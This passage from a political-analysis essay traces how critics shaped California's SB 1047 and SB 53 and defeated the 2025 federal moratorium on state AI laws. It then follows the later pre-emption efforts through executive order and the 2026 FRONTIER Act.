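Criticism changed the bill before it reached the governor. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts ten major revisions. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, asked for changes in the summer of 2024, and in August Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had caused any harm. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's requests and the resulting amendments are the most direct evidence that a critic influenced the bill, because both are on record.

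### The veto and its stated reasons

Legislators were much more receptive to the risk critics than the governor was. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May, according to California Compute, and the Assembly passed it by 41 to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give people a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

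He rejected the bill that the risk critics had asked for but, on paper, accepted their premise. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said that those who saw no problem to solve were wrong.

His stated reasons are hard to take entirely at face value. If small models were his chief worry, he could have asked for a broader bill, which the companies lobbying for a veto would have liked even less. His other objection resembles Ng's argument that governments should regulate applications instead of models. He also points out near the beginning of the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was also thinking about the state's economy.

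Harms critics did better than risk critics in California that month. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* notes that Newsom had just signed some of the country's toughest laws against election deepfakes, and measures to protect Hollywood workers from unauthorised use of AI. Salvaggio saw the reverse in policy discussions. The harms bills may have been easier to sign because they regulated particular uses, had organised workers' support and placed fewer demands on the largest companies.

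The advocacy groups blamed the industry for the veto. The AI Now Institute argues that companies encouraged the federal government to follow their lead on AI safety, then fought hard against even a narrow state law. Lobbying, Li's arguments and the Democrats' objections are all plausible explanations for the veto. Since all three opposed the bill, the veto can't show which of them persuaded Newsom.

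*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. These groups had reason to present the defeat favourably, but other states did take up the idea. R Street noted in mid-2025 that New York's legislature had passed a similar bill.

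### The expert group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help advise the state on frontier AI. She led the advisory group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked with Kapoor on the marginal risk of open models, was one of the group's lead writers.

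The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that governments protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside researchers assess models. The final version said that evidence that AI could help novices make weapons had grown since the draft. The report took no position on any bill.

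Wiener had already introduced SB 53, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers and to plan a public computing centre. In July 2025 he added disclosure requirements and said that he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The two bills differed in several ways:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
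| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ calculations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
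| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices to the public and penalizes them for misleading people or breaking their own rules. SB 1047 would also have required them to meet a standard of care that the state could enforce.

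Li's group probably helped SB 53 become law. Wiener added the new duties within a month of the group's final report and cited it as his source. The report probably also made the bill easier for Newsom to sign. He had vetoed an earlier safety bill, but experts he had chosen, including Li, a prominent opponent of that bill, had recommended the main ideas of this one. The theory of surprising validators predicts this effect, although Newsom did not say that Li's earlier opposition had made her advice more persuasive.

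The group's influence had limits, however. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans and whistleblower protections, so Wiener did not get those ideas from the group. The group also favoured assessment by outsiders, but SB 53 does not require it. On that point, the law is closer to what companies wanted.

SB 53 also weakens Newsom's main reason for the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and leaves out the small, specialised models that he had worried about. He could reply that a disclosure law creates less false security because it does not imply that anyone has the technology under control. But he was evidently willing to sign a law that singled out the largest models once it required less of their developers.

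Other circumstances had also changed. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only hesitant support, endorsed SB 53 outright. Newsom had said in his veto message that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. By September 2025 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, though it had come close to restricting laws like SB 53 in every state.

### The Senate votes on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, and in May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate rules for budget bills required the moratorium to be linked to federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the Senate version tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said this version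 would put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and listed David Sacks among its supporters. Unlike those companies, Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that this had annoyed the White House.

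Seventeen Republican governors, 40 attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that it would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. These officials were defending their own laws and powers, which they had reason to do whatever they thought of AI companies, so their opposition does not show that critics had persuaded them.

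On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but the contest was closer than that count suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four of them to reach a majority of 51. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already said they opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee brought the number to 50 and Susan Collins of Maine to 51. After that, the other 48 Republicans who voted to remove the ban, including Ted Cruz, could not change the result.

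Transformer also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as a rebel. If he would have voted against the ban anyway, Blackburn's vote wasn't needed once Collins had decided to oppose it. But Collins signed on to an amendment that Blackburn had filed, and she might not have joined one that only Democrats supported.

### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Blackburn criticised the ban in June. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban from ten years to five. The compromise also exempted some state laws, including ones against child sexual abuse material and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She withdrew from the deal at about 8 p.m. on Monday and an hour later filed an amendment to remove the ban.

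Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, claimed much of the credit. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, by the journalist Tina Nguyen, describes how Davis took over the first hour of Bannon's programme on Monday morning to attack "AI amnesty". Davis said that 3,000 people then made 9,000 contacts with senators. If these had been split evenly among the 53 Republicans, each office would have received about 170 in a day. Bannon also telephoned Blackburn and told her his audience would support her if she abandoned the deal.

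Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Senators rarely like to admit that a podcaster changed their vote, but Bannon had an interest in appearing powerful. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which opposed the ban, told Nguyen that events had gone much as Bannon and Davis described. His account is somewhat more believable because he could have claimed more of the credit for groups like his own.

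Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives more weight to the wording of the compromise. On Sunday night LawAI, a legal research organisation, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could have argued in court that a child safety law was too burdensome. Advocacy groups told Senate leaders about the analysis on Monday.

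Blackburn's public statements fit this explanation well. She wanted to protect children and performers when she first criticised the ban, when she negotiated the exemptions and when she withdrew. Performers matter in Tennessee, whose music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices in 2024. According to Transformer, she had also hoped the deal would help her bill on children's online safety. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports her argument in the Senate that states had passed protections while the federal government had failed to.

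Both accounts can be true. The lawyers may have given Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon may have assured her that leaving would not lose her conservative support. This is an inference, because nobody has published what she knew and when. She may also have had a personal motive to protect the powers of state government, since she announced in August 2025 that she was running for governor.

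If the ban failed because of its wording, harms critics and lawyers made the difference. Transformer argued that the ban would have passed if it had covered only laws about extreme risks, like SB 1047. Risk critics belonged to the winning coalition, but by this account they won because other people cared about children, copyright and singers' voices.

### What Republican critics could do that Democrats could not

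The Senate came close to directly testing whether the sponsor's party mattered. On 30 June Cantwell and Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced an amendment to remove the ban. Cantwell then introduced the same amendment with Blackburn, a Republican, and the Senate passed that version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side.

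This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the Senate did not vote on Markey's version. The change of sponsor also changed Blackburn's own vote, since she had been ready to support the compromise hours earlier. Still, it's reasonable to infer that Collins and others found it easier to join a Republican, which would fit the experiments on health care and climate change.

Blackburn was willing to work across party lines. She had held an online discussion with Cantwell and two attorneys general on 18 June, well before Bannon called. Democrats and advocacy groups supplied most of what the Republicans needed to win, including 47 of the 51 votes and the legal analysis. People outside Bannon's audience called senators too, and the Writers Guild of America East, a union, urged people to do so in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI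 Moratorium Amendment*.

President Trump's silence may have mattered more than anything his allies said. Davis told reporters that he had asked Trump to stay neutral. Supporters of the ban expected the president to endorse it at about one in the morning, but he never did, and by four o'clock the remaining Republicans had given up. Axios (2025) noted that he had never publicly said anything specific about the ban. Republican senators could therefore vote against it without defying him. Some also had practical reasons to do so. According to another Axios report (2025), they valued their states' existing AI laws and worried about the broadband grants.

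*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Republicans, including the majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to revive the ban in November of that year. They wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) described an opposing coalition that stretched from Bannon to Governor Newsom. Trump, who had not taken a side in the earlier attempt, supported the ban this time, but Semafor reported that House Republicans failed to get it into the bill.

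Trump's silence in July therefore can't be the whole reason that pre-emption keeps failing. But the defence bill was also a harder route than a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with 51 votes, or 50 and the vice-president's. Most other bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster, so even with all 53 Republicans in support, the ban would have needed seven Democrats. Pre-emption may also fail for reasons unrelated to AI's critics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the older dispute over privacy law the nearest precedent and notes that disagreement over pre-emption has doomed privacy bills too.

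California's SB 1047 and the moratorium both failed after prominent members of the governing party publicly opposed them, Democrats in the first case and Republicans in the second. Such opposition makes it harder for a leader to present a measure as a test of party loyalty, whether the opponents are criticising AI companies or defending them. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since politicians may also speak out because they already expect a measure to fail.

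### Pre-emption by order and by statute

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, which needed no vote in Congress. The order called for a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) formally established the group on 9 January. The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March.

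The order named only one state law, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department joined the case later that month, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity.

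An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs judges to agree with it. But the order moved the dispute from Congress to the courts, where Republican critics have less influence. The many calls that Bannon's audience can make to a senator's office don't change the constitutional question a judge has to decide.

In Congress, supporters of pre-emption began to offer something in return:

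| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New duties for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcement | None |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | Five-year ban with exemptions, tied to broadband money | None |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Three-year block on laws about AI development | Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
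| December 2026 | Two House bills | Stronger state laws stay in force | Oversight by a regulator that can block dangerous models |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill introduced in July included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

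The defeats of 2025 probably meant that Republicans had to concede more to get pre-emption, though this too is an inference. They needed Democratic votes to pass a ban, so Trahan could ask for duties that Cruz had never proposed. For the same reason, Democrats influenced these terms more than Bannon did. The attack on Hugging Face and the September resignations also helped Democrats get them, since both came before the December bills.

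Republican critics have been less successful at passing rules of their own. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that Hawley was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make it permanent. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said companies could regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but still wanted the industry to take the lead.

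In October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Hawley's campaign was exposing a split among Republicans. Such a split can help stop a bill, but Hawley will struggle to pass one while many of his colleagues agree with Johnson.

The same pattern appeared in the states. Republicans had helped to save the states' power to regulate AI, but they had more trouble persuading their own legislatures to use it. Democratic-led states generally moved ahead with broader proposals in 2026, while AI bills stalled in Republican-led ones. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to "silencing states", although he also supported a federal standard. His own bill was not going to pass that session.
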